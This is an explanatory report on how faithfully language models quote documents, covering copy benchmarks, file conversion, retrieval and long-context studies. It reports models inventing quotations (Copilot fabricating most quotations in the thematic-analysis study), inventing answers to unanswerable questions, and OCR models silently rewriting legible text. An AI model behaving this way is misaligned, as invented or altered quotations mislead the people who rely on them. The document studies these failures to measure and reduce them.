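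Zhang and colleagues call the first three models in the table "frontier LLMs", but two are a nano and a lite version, which their makers sell as small and cheap. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large recent model. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the strongest systems, and neither it nor the clinical study includes any model released after October 2026.

### Why one model scores 99% and 56%

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the clinical study, 99.2% of its quotations passed, while on the contract task 56.03% of its outputs were correct. Several differences between the tasks lower the second figure.

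A model that chooses its own quotation can pick a convenient sentence and stop anywhere, but the contract task fixes where each quoted clause must start and end. If the reference includes the clause number and heading, an output that starts with the clause's first sentence is wrong, even if it copies every word correctly.

The contract outputs are also much longer, and a single error makes the whole output count as wrong. The sample task in the paper's appendix asks for four clauses, one of which is a long paragraph in capitals about which courts have jurisdiction. If a model gets each clause exactly right 86.5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.865 to the fourth power, or about 56%. A model that scores 56% on whole outputs may therefore score much higher on single clauses.

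The clinical checker also ignores typographic differences that the benchmark counts as errors. JSON makes exact quotation harder because line breaks and quotation marks inside a clause must be escaped with a backslash. Finally, the clinical study ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a high level of reasoning, which may have helped.

The random strings help to separate these causes, because the model only has to copy the string it is given, without finding a passage or judging where a clause begins and ends. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 248 of 250 long strings correctly, so an inability to copy is unlikely to explain its failures on 44% of contracts. The small models do make copying errors, getting only between 43% and 67% of the strings right. In one case that Zhang and colleagues traced, a model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of a key and copied the surrounding characters correctly.

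### Whether the contract failures are copying errors

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) raised all three small models above 90% on contracts, with only 658 examples, each used once. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that the models could already copy most of the text but had not learned the conventions: which heading to include, where a clause ends and how to lay out the JSON.

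Fine-tuning evidently taught Qwen3-4B the form of a contract answer but did little for its ability to copy arbitrary characters. Its contract score rose from 5.67% to 90.07%, while its score on random strings rose only from 53.60% to 56.00%, even though the training data included 2,250 random-string examples. The distinction is less clear for the other two models, which improved greatly on both tasks.

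Other results in the paper point the same way:

- Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that copies the longest stretch of source text continuing what the model has begun. The rule can't change a word inside the stretch it copies, yet it scored 12.41% on papers and zero on contracts. The researchers attribute such failures to starting or stopping in the wrong place.
- They also trained CopyGen, their add-on for controlling copying, on papers and code and then tested it on contracts. It left the contract score of Qwen3-8B at exactly 16.31%. Training on contracts raised the score to 34.75%. Whatever the add-on learned about copying in general was of no use without examples of contracts.
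- Rewording the contract instruction made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B, which scored between 14.89% and 16.31%. Adding some randomness to its choice of tokens made little difference either. On papers, by contrast, one rewording cut its score from 77.24% to 55.86%, so even a score for exact copying depends on how the researcher phrases the request.

The examples in the appendix also suggest that some reference answers may be poor quotations. In the contract example, a document code, "201380721_5", interrupts a sentence, apparently because it was at the foot of a page. The printed output keeps the code and the blank line after it. A model that left out the code would give a lawyer a cleaner quotation but fail the test. In the example from a scientific paper, a sentence in the source ends with the reference number "[33]", which the printed output omits. If that output is the reference answer,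 a model that copied the source perfectly would be marked wrong.

One example can't show how common this is, but the scores on papers fit the idea that the reference answers follow a convention, such as dropping reference numbers, that a model can learn from examples but can't guess from the instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored no better on them than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, and slightly worse than the nano and lite models. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B scored above 92%.

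Without any special training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got ten times as many contracts right as Qwen3-4B, so general ability matters as well as conventions. Besides drift and overrun, Zhang and colleagues give an example of a model that stopped a sentence too soon, but they do not count the contract errors by type. The 44% of outputs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro got wrong therefore include an unknown mix of altered words, wrong boundaries and faulty layout, and only the altered words would mislead someone reading the quotation.

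### A dispute over interview transcripts

Social scientists have reached opposite conclusions about how often models invent quotations in thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads interviews or documents, identifies recurring themes and illustrates each with quotations. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) searched for health researchers who had published both a thematic analysis and the data behind it, and found five such datasets. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset to Microsoft's Copilot with a single prompt asking for the entire analysis in 800 words, including four to eight themes, the number of participants behind each theme, and quotations.

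Two researchers checked each output by searching the data for each full quotation, then for runs of three words and for key words. They classed a quotation as fabricated if they found nothing similar. Averaged over the five datasets, 36.0% of Copilot's quotations were verbatim, 6.5% had altered wording with the same message, and 57.5% were fabricated. One passage in the article gives the last two rates as 9.3% and 44.5%, but those numbers are the standard deviations.

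The averages imply only 58 quotations in total, of which 33 were fabricated. In one dataset all 14 quotations were accurate, so the fabrications were all among the 44 quotations in the other four. Some fabrications may have been loose summaries in quotation marks. Jowsey and colleagues suggest that one, a sentence about immigration and health workers in Scotland, could be a blend of several statements, though they could not identify any of the originals. *Correction* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025), published two months after the article, replaced the supplementary table of quotations and the chart of their accuracy but listed no change to the rates in the article.

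The same check also produced figures for human researchers, which are rare. In the five published analyses, an average of 79.1% of quotations were verbatim, 6.2% had altered wording, and 14.8% could not be found in the data. The last figure is probably too high, because one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews and the missing quotations may come from the other 39.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, repeated the test on one of the five datasets, which contains interviews with parents who have traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who support such parents. Copilot had produced eight quotations from this dataset, of which Jowsey and colleagues classed seven as fabricated and one as modified. De Paoli used OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it one interview at a time. The first prompt asked only for codes, which are short labels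 for points in the interview, each with a quotation. The codes were grouped into themes in a later step. This produced 273 quotations. De Paoli checked 21 against the transcripts and traced every one.

Four of the 21 had words missing, however. De Paoli describes these as quotations with an ellipsis, but the paper's example doesn't mark the omission. In the transcript, a practitioner complains that there is never any childcare for parents who attend group therapy, mentions school holidays, and calls this a basic thing that the service should provide. The model's version ends "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", which seems to mean that the service has no childcare to provide. By a strict count this is an altered quotation, and if the other three are similar, only 17 of the 21, or 81%, were verbatim.

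The sample is also too small to establish a low rate. With no fabrications among 21 quotations, the true rate could still be about 13%. The true share of shortened quotations could be from about 5% to 40%.

De Paoli blames Copilot's poor result on a test that gave it too much text and too many tasks at once. An observation by Jowsey and colleagues supports this. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of data, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. If the later pages never reached the model, it couldn't have quoted from them. But De Paoli changed the software, the amount of text, the prompt and the division of the task at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

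The two results are compatible. Jowsey and colleagues showed that a widely used product, given a whole dataset and one prompt in 2024, invented at least some of its quotations in four cases out of five. De Paoli showed that language models don't inherently do this, since an older model with a better procedure can produce quotations that are all traceable. Neither result is a good estimate for current models, and De Paoli's doesn't show how many quotations are exact.

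### News answers

Broadcasters have run the largest human-assessed tests of AI assistants, but their best-known figures do not measure misquotation. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, with journalists working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The study built on an earlier one by the BBC.

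ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in the BBC's February 2025 study, compared with 37% in the BBC's later round of tests. The 37% is not the rate for all 22 broadcasters in the later research. ASIS also reports that 31% of answers in the EBU study had sourcing problems, such as crediting incorrect information to a news outlet. The EBU assesses the accuracy of direct quotes separately from sourcing, context and the distinction between opinion and fact. An answer can be counted in any of these percentages without containing a quotation, so none of them is a rate of altered quotations.

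News assistants also have a harder task than the models in the clinical study, because they usually have to find the article before quoting it. When a quotation is wrong, the model may have miscopied the article, used a different version or never retrieved it.

### What each rate measures

| Measurement | Result | Counted out of | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, clinical answers | 66.2% to 100% passed | Quotations that the model chose | The words are in the cited section, allowing for differences in typography, capitals and reference markers, and for ellipses |
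| Zhang and colleagues, contracts, before fine-tuning | 5.67% to 56.03% correct | Whole outputs, each with the clauses requested | The entire output, including layout, is identical to the reference answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, random strings, before fine-tuning | 42.80% to 99.20% correct | Whole outputs, each with one string | Every character of the string is right |
| Jowsey and colleagues, Copilot | 57.5% fabricated, 6.5% modified | Quotations, averaged over five datasets | People found no similar sentence in the data, or found one with different wording and the same message |
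| De Paoli, GPT-4o | 21 of 21 traced, 4 of them shortened | A sample of 273 quotations | The author found the passage in the transcripts, even if words were missing from the middle |
| ASIS, on the BBC's two rounds of tests | 51% and 37% with significant issues | Answers about the news, with or without quotations | Assessors found a serious problem of any kind |

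## How file conversion and retrieval change the text a model can quote

A model that copies perfectly also copies any errors in the text it receives. The perfect scores in the clinical study show that the quotations matched the converted guidelines, but not that the conversion was accurate.

### Extracting text from a PDF

A PDF describes how a page looks. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) explains that the format stores text by coordinates rather than in reading order, that unusual fonts can make characters hard to decode, and that a scanned document may contain only images.

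If the file does contain text, extraction software reads the stored characters and uses their positions to guess the order. It rarely mistakes one digit for another, but it can put the right words in the wrong order. Suppose the imaginary manual prints the pump rule in the left of two columns:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| The operator shall not restart the | Drain valves stay open while the |
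| pump until the pressure falls below | standby pump is running, and the |
| 3.5 bar, except under section 7.2. | operator closes them afterwards. |

Conversion software that reads straight across a two-column page mixes the columns together, producing text such as "The operator shall not restart the Drain valves stay open while the pump until the pressure falls below standby pump is running". A model may work out the original sentence and quote it correctly, but a search of the converted text won't find the quotation. The search will find a quotation that copies the jumbled text, even though that wording isn't in the original document.

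*Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026) lists other faults of this kind of extraction: headers and footers mixed into the body text, hyphens left over from line breaks, and tables reduced to fragments that no longer show their row and column. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which describes a collection of scanned books from Harvard Library, also reports page numbers and running heads in the middle of the text. The project trained a small model to recognize the type of each line so that software could reassemble the pages.

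After file conversion, a footnote can end up far from the sentence it qualifies, or in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page. A footnote marker can also merge with a number, so that "3.5" followed by a raised 1 becomes "3.51". The system in *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) removes headers and footers and stores footnotes separately. When a search finds a footnote, the system also returns the sections that belong with it.

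Converters have to translate formulas because plain text has no fractions or subscripts. They usually use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, so even a perfect quotation of a formula reproduces the converter's notation. In *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025), the best systems scored above 9.6 out of 10 on artificial test files, but some high-scoring systems occasionally made severe errors.

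Smaller differences mostly affect the software that checks quotations. A PDF may store the letters "fi" as a single character, or use spaces that are invisible on the page. The pipeline in *Lightweight and Production-Ready PDF Visual Element Parsing* (2026) replaces both with ordinary characters and rejoins words split across lines.

Conversion can also keep every word but lose the formatting that shows which words the author emphasized. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, scanned 6,462 policy documents in Word format. About a third contained red text or highlighting, and 10.3% used it on a sentence that states an obligation. They then asked a model to list the requirements that the author had singled out, and scored the lists by F1, which is 1 for a perfect list. With the formatting preserved as tags, the score was 0.690 on 76 documents. It fell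 to 0.150 with Docling, a widely used converter, and to 0.075 with plain text.

If a draft contract crosses out "3.5" and inserts "4.0", a converter that ignores the strikethrough produces "3.5 4.0 bar", and a model may quote the deleted figure as current. At first, the parser that Zhao and colleagues built missed tracked changes, headers, footers and footnotes altogether.

### Reading the page as an image

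A scan needs software that turns images of letters into text. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies characters from their shapes. Newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes an image and writes out the text token by token. Such a model can use context to read a smudged word, but it can also replace a legible but unlikely word with a likely one.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether 15 systems copy altered text exactly or correct it. They took ordinary web text and altered about 5% of the characters, for example by scrambling the middle of a word so that "standard" became "sdanartd". They then rendered each text as a clean page with every letter legible. In the scrambling test, traditional OCR and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original English word. But Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, restored 27.35% of the scrambled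 words, and olmOCR-2-7B, which specializes in documents, restored 58.63%. The changes also led to errors in the surrounding text. One model's error rate on unaltered words rose to 7.3 times its normal level.

The prompt was only a request for the text and did not forbid corrections. Real contracts also don't contain scrambled words, so these rates don't predict how often a model will alter a part number or an oddly spelled defined term. But they do show that a converter can change clearly printed text before it reaches the answering model.

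A stricter prompt does not prevent models from correcting misspellings in the source. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested models on 175 pages from microfilm of documents produced mainly under the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They told the models to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text, but one version of Qwen 3.6 still corrected the misspelling "avejas", though it left "permamentes" unchanged.

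That model was nevertheless the most accurate system on a typical page. Its median character error rate was 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best of the traditional systems. Its mean rate was much higher, at 11.17%, because a few pages had very high error rates. Some models left out large parts of a page or repeated text endlessly.

Even the best median word error rate, 5.01%, is too high for reliable quotation. If errors were independent, a sentence as long as the pump rule (18 words) would come through intact only about 40% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is better, but a researcher who needs exact wording from such pages still has to look at the images.

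Traditional OCR made more errors in this test, but many are easy to notice, such as "pressnre" for "pressure". A vision-language model's errors are harder to notice because they read like normal text. Wrong numbers are hard to notice with either method.

### How accurate current converters are

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a test of 58 systems on 1,475 pages. Language models wrote the pages as web documents, so the correct text is known exactly. Each page exists as a clean image, an artificially damaged image, and a copy that someone has photographed, photocopied or shared as a compressed screenshot.

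The overall score combines text, tables and formulas. The best average over the three versions was 79.69 out of 100, and the average system scored 63.84. Scores were 11.61 points lower on the photographed and shared pages than on clean ones. For text alone, the best score was 78.0, which corresponds to an average edit distance of 22%. A single missing paragraph adds hundreds of edits, so this figure does not mean that the system misread 22% of the characters.

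Individual errors are more informative for someone who wants to quote:

| Printed on the page | Converted text | System |
|---|---|---|
| USD 426,370.00 | USD 420,370.00 | GLM-OCR |
| +11% | 112% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| δ3-δ50 (thicknesses) | 53-550 | FD-RL |
| Jerusalem Artichoke / Hazelnut / Truffle | The same line without "Hazelnut" | MinerU2.5-Pro |

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the scoring in *ParseBench-2* so that one critical error, such as a changed amount, should lower a page's score by at least ten points out of 100. They tested 44 configurations on 4,317 pages. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.7 on text, the highest among the ten best systems overall. The overall winner, with 90.1, was a parser made by LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark and decided how severe each error was.

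The project also shows that an output with a serious error can score well. Mistral's OCR system invented a table of percentages on one page, and an older metric gave the output 98.6, the same as an output without the invention. The new metric gave the output with the invented table 58.7. In an early version of the new metric for tables, the penalty for inserting a decimal point, such as turning 35 into 3.5, was too small in 44% of the tables the researchers tried.

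### A quotation that matches the wrong text

Suppose a company converts the bill of lading in the table above with GLM-OCR and asks a model for the total. The model quotes "USD 420,370.00". The checking software finds this figure in the converted text and reports an exact match, even though the printed total is $6,000 higher.

Searching the converted text for the quote cannot find this error, however strict the match. The quote has to be checked against the original page, most simply by showing the reader an image of the quoted lines. Converting the file by two different methods and comparing the numbers would also catch many errors, since unrelated systems rarely misread the same digit. Sometimes the document itself provides a check. GLM-OCR preserved the correct amount in words on the same bill, so comparing the words with the figures would have revealed the mistake.

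Conversion also determines what a later search can find. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) fed the output of several OCR systems to the same question-answering program. With perfect text, the program answered every question correctly. On tables that run across two pages, its accuracy ranged from 25.74% to 74.59%, depending on the OCR system.

### Where the pieces begin and end

A retrieval system usually divides documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance to the question and gives the model only the top few. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. Other methods follow the document's sections or ask a language model to choose the boundaries.

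Prior, Milanova and Schultz (2026), in *Chunking German Legal Code*, give an example in which a language model split text from the German Civil Code into chunks and wrongly put a boundary between the first two sentences of Section 112(1). This provision concerns minors who run a business with the permission of their legal representative and the family court. The first sentence states that "the minor has unlimited capacity to contract" for the transactions the business involves. The second excludes transactions for which the representative would need the court's approval.

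Suppose a 17-year-old shop owner asks whether she can sign a loan agreement alone, and a loan is one of the excluded transactions. The system ranks the chunk containing the first sentence highest and passes it to the model without the next chunk. The model answers that she can and quotes the rule. The quotation matches the Civil Code word for word and comes from the right section, so it passes an exact check, but the answer is wrong because the model never received the exception.

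Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways of dividing and searching the Code on 525 questions from laypeople. The best method, searching by subsection, found only 47% of the relevant sections in its top ten results. Searching by whole section found 46%, and fixed-length chunks did worst. However, questions in everyday language are an unusually hard test.

In one experiment, the retrieval system matched a small chunk and then returned the whole section it came from. This design works well for quotation because a short chunk is easy to match and the whole section includes any neighboring exception. Overlapping chunks help less. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) adds an extra chunk across each boundary, made from the end of one chunk and the beginning of the next. That would put the two sentences of section 112(1) in one chunk, but it can't connect a rule with an exception forty pages away.

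Some retrieval systems follow cross-references. The one in *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026), designed for a United Nations vehicle regulation, finds the paragraphs and tables that each chunk mentions and includes their text. *StrucChunk* (2026) adds only a 200-character summary of each provision mentioned. The summary takes less space than the full text, but its wording may differ from the law's, and the model could quote it as if it were the law itself.

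### Ranking the pieces

A search by words gives a high rank to sections that contain the words of the question, especially rare ones. The standard formula is BM25. For each word w in the question, it adds

IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / [f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A)]

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the section, L is the section's length and A is the average section length. IDF(w) is larger for words that appear in few sections. Zhang and colleagues set k to 1.5 and b to 0.75 in the clinical study. With these values, a word that occurs once in a section of average length counts for 1 × IDF(w), and one that occurs four times counts for about 1.8 × IDF(w), so each repetition adds less than the one before.

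A vector search compares the meaning of the question with that of each section. An embedding model converts the question and each section into lists of numbers, q and s, and the program ranks sections by the cosine of the angle between them, q·s / (‖q‖‖s‖). This can match "When may I turn the pump back on?" to a rule about restarting, but a keyword search is better at finding an exact string such as "section 7.2".

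A third method is to have a language model read a list of the sections and choose. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a summary of about 250 characters for each guideline section. They compared the three methods by how often the results included the section from which each of the 222 questions came:

| Method | Sections returned | Right section included |
|---|---|---|
| Words (BM25) | 5 | 72.5% |
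| Words (BM25) | 10 | 80.6% |
| Vectors | 5 | 79.7% |
| Vectors | 10 | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 3.3 on average | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 on average | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.2 on average | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.9 on average | 93.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the right section more often when selecting about four sections than the vector search did when returning ten, but the comparison is somewhat biased toward the model. GPT-4o mini wrote both the questions and the summaries, so the two may emphasize the same points. The vector search also used a single vector for most sections, which blurs the details of long ones. A stronger embedding model or smaller chunks might have improved its results.

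DeepSeek-V4-Flash also chose the sections for the quotation test. At its average rate, about 18 of the 222 questions would have gone to the answering models without the section they came from. Another section may have contained the answer to some of them, so probably fewer questions lacked usable evidence.

### Missing passages and near-duplicates

If the passage is missing, the safe response is to report that the text provided doesn't contain it. A prompt that requires a quotation for every claim encourages the model to supply one from memory or guesswork. Software can catch most invented quotations by searching the source document for the words. A retrieval failure that leaves out only an exception is harder to detect, because the quoted words still match the source.

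Near-duplicates cause errors that a search may not catch. The manual's rules for the main and standby pumps have almost the same vectors, so either may rank first. If the system passes on only the standby rule, the model may answer a question about the main pump by quoting "2.5 bar" exactly. Successive editions of a standard or drafts of a contract carry the same risk on a larger scale because most of their sentences are identical. Ranking doesn't show which edition is in force, so the system should restrict the search to the right edition first, then give the model each passage with its title, date and section number.

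### Retrieving passages or reading the whole document

If a document fits in the context window, the system can skip retrieval. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) was an early comparison of working with and without retrieval, using models from 2023 and earlier and documents averaging about 1,300 to 8,500 words. The models cited numbered paragraphs or sentences as evidence rather than quoting them. GPT-4 scored 60.33 out of 100 for evidence when it read the whole document and cited as it answered. It scored 44.00 when a search program chose the evidence first, usually just two paragraphs.

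GPT-4 closed most of that gap, scoring 57.17, when it chose evidence from ten retrieved passages. GPT-3.5 did slightly better this way than with the whole document. This suggests that the problem was more retrieving too little than retrieval itself. The result also depended on the model's ability. Longchat-7B, a small model, scored 18.33 when it cited directly and 40.50 when a search looked for evidence after it had answered.

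Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested commercial products the way a reporter might use them. They collected 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok, mostly news articles and legal papers, and asked five questions about sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT, which accepted only 100 documents, and Google's NotebookLM retrieved passages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro processed the full text, about 923,000 tokens for the largest set. One researcher checked the answers sentence by sentence and found errors in 40% of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% of the answers from NotebookLM.

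Most of the errors were overconfident interpretations, such as an unsupported remark about an article's intended audience or a senator's opinion restated as fact, so these rates do not measure misquotation. Hagar and colleagues mention that "several" errors contained fabricated quotations but give no number. The results also do not show that retrieval is safer, since ChatGPT retrieved passages and did no better than Gemini. NotebookLM gave two faulty answers out of 15, a sample so small that its true error rate could be as high as 40%.

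Whether to use retrieval should depend on the size of the material and the kind of question. Retrieval is unavoidable when a collection is too large for the context window. It also works well when the user wants one identifiable provision, as long as the system passes the model the complete section and the definitions and exceptions it refers to.

For a single contract or standard that fits in the model's context window, reading the whole text is usually safer, even though models may overlook material in a very long input. A 200-page contract at 500 words a page has about 100,000 words, far fewer than Gemini received in the TikTok test. Having the whole text matters most when an answer depends on provisions scattered through the document, or on whether a provision is missing. A model that has seen five chunks can quote a termination clause accurately, but it has no basis for saying that the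 contract contains no other termination clause.

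## How document length affects quoting

A model that receives a whole document can quote any passage in it, but it first has to find the right one. Whether this gets harder with length depends on whether "length" refers to the document, the distance between a passage and the answer that quotes it, or the quotation itself.

Suppose a user's question follows a 300-page manual. A rule on page 2 is almost 300 pages from the answer, while a rule on page 299 is about a page away. Adding a 50-page appendix lengthens the document, but it moves a rule farther from the answer only if it is inserted after that rule. A longer quotation also gives the model more chances to miscopy a word, even if the document is only one page long.

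### Why the right passage gets harder to find

At each step, attention gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with a higher weight has more influence on what the model writes next. Suppose the token that the model needs scores higher by d than each of n competing tokens, and the competitors all have the same score. The weight on the needed token is then

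1 / (1 + n × e^(−d))

With a score gap of d = 10, the needed token gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. With d = 20, it gets 99.8% even among a million. This calculation is simplified, since real models make many of them in parallel and their scores vary. But it shows how one model can miss a passage in a long text that another model finds because it separates the passage more sharply from the rest.

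Near-duplicate passages, such as the manual's rules for the main and standby pumps, may get similar weights in a document of any length, but longer documents tend to contain more near-duplicates. A lease with ten schedules, for example, may have ten versions of the same payment clause.

A model that picks the wrong passage may still quote it accurately. If it correctly copies "2.5 bar" from the standby rule when a different rule applies, the quotation passes an exact-match check. Longer documents could therefore lead to more irrelevant quotations without changing the verbatim compliance rate.

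Unrelated text distracts a model less than related text does. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect by padding the same questions to 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens with text filtered to share few names with the original. The models cited numbered chunks of text and did not have to quote them. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the citation score (F1) of Llama 3.1 8B fell by about ten points between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The larger Llama 3.1 70B lost little, and GPT-4o hardly changed. These are models from 2024, and 32,000 tokens is now a short input, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

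On another set of questions, using vector search to cut the average input from about 35,000 tokens to 10,000 raised the citation score of Llama 3.1 70B from 25.13 to 51.60. Replacing every chunk with a summary raised the score to 60.97, but a model can't quote a document's exact words from a summary.

### Where the passage is

Many models use the beginning and end of a long input better than its middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". Yeginbergen and colleagues found a preference for the beginning alone. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B-it, questions from the biomedical dataset BioASQ, with five documents for each question. The first two documents received 81.8% of the models' citations, compared with the 40% they would have received if citations had been spread evenly.

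The models may have produced this pattern by stopping at the first adequate passage, rather than because they had trouble finding later ones. The documents were short, and more than one of them could support an answer. Either way, someone reading a contract could miss exceptions, which often come well after the general rule. Copilot showed a similar pattern with the interview data of Jowsey and colleagues, taking most of its quotations from the first few pages.

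A common way to test the effect of position is to hide a fact, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack", and ask for it. Chroma, a database company, points out that this is a simple task, since the question often shares words with the hidden sentence. For a harder test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted a paragraph of invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, at ten positions and in texts of ten lengths, up to the longest that each model accepts. They then asked 30 questions, some answered explicitly in the inserted paragraph, some requiring an inference, and some with no answer in the text.

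Each test was run twice, the second time with an added instruction not to make anything up. The table gives the share of questions each model handled correctly.

| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Explicit facts, all lengths | Explicit facts, longest input | The same, with the instruction | No answer in the text, longest input | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
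| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 84.0% | 86.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 missed a third of the facts in one text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost everything in a text nearly six times as long. The size of a model's context window is therefore a poor guide to how well the model uses it. The two models that had trouble with length, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also affected by where the facts appeared. GPT-5 mini's score fell to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only about half of the inference questions correctly when the facts were near the middle. The other two models found explicit facts almost equally well at every position.

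In another test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through the longest input. GPT-5 mini answered all ten explicit questions when the facts were mostly near the two ends, and none when they clustered around the center. The paper puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about one in 100,000. That calculation assumes the ten answers were independent, but they came from one run of the model, so a single failure may explain all ten misses.

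The grader, another copy of GPT-5 mini, accepted paraphrases, so these figures measure how often a model found a fact, not how often it quoted the text exactly.

### The cost of "Don't make it up"

The added instruction was to answer that a fact was not mentioned if the text neither stated nor implied it. With the longest input, this raised GPT-5 mini's score on unanswerable questions by 17 points but lowered its score on explicit facts by 17 points, because the model reported that facts were missing when they were there. Most of these failures occurred when the input exceeded 60% of the maximum length and the facts were in the middle or later part of the text. For the other three models, the instruction changed neither score by more than three points.

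An instruction to quote only passages that exist may prevent some fabricated quotations, but it may also lead a model to report that a long contract has no termination clause when it has one. That error is harder to catch than a false quotation because there is no quoted text to search for.

### Invented answers in longer collections

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran 35 open-weight models on a total of 172 billion tokens. Software generated the documents by filling in templates from a database, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions had no answer because they were about something that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about a detail missing from one of them. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions for which a model invented an answer. It does not measure misquotation, because the models did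 not have to quote and there was no passage to misquote.

Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that a model achieved at each length under any settings.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
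| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.31% | 22.08% | 41.04% |

The best rate rose about ninefold across the three lengths, from 1.19% to 3.19% to 10.25%, but these figures don't all come from the same model. GLM 4.5, the best model at the two shorter lengths, was not among the 11 that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next was the best at that length, and its rate rose only from 7.04% to 10.25%.

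Up to 128,000 tokens, the choice of model affected the rate of invented answers far more than document length did. At 32,000 tokens, rates ranged from 1.19% to 78.27% across models. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven, and the median change was an increase of just under four percentage points. Some of the decreases don't indicate greater reliability. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, invented fewer answers at the longer length, but its overall accuracy also dropped, from 54% to 44%.

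The sharp rise in invented answers came between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. All 11 models invented answers at a higher rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, although Qwen3 4B's rate rose by less than a percentage point. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 went from inventing about one answer in eight or ten to inventing about half or more. A model that works well with one contract may fail badly when a user adds the contract's amendments and schedules.

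Answering questions that have an answer in one document is closer to quoting, since the model has to find a particular passage. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 92.86% of these questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 81.71% at 200,000. Finding facts is a separate ability from reporting that they are absent. Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of the answerable questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, but it invented answers to about half of the unanswerable ones.

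Long inputs also caused some models to repeat text endlessly. This happened most often at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the choice of tokens and is a natural setting for exact copying. In the most extreme case, endless output was 48 times as common at zero as at a temperature of 1.

In the Balzac test, by contrast, invented answers were hardly more common with the longest input than on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 86.5% of unanswerable questions correctly across all lengths and 86.0% at a million tokens. The two studies have no models in common, which may explain the whole difference. The material may also matter, because documents made from templates resemble one another, so a longer collection contains more near-matches to what the question asks about. Little in Balzac resembles the inserted facts. Contracts and standards are probably more like the template documents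 because they repeat clauses.

### Reproducing an earlier passage

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) comes closer to quoting because the model has to reproduce a text from earlier in its input. As *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes the task, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for poems, riddles, letters and other short pieces. The user repeats some requests word for word and gets a different reply each time. At the end, the model has to return a random string of letters followed by one particular reply, such as the sixth riddle about cars.

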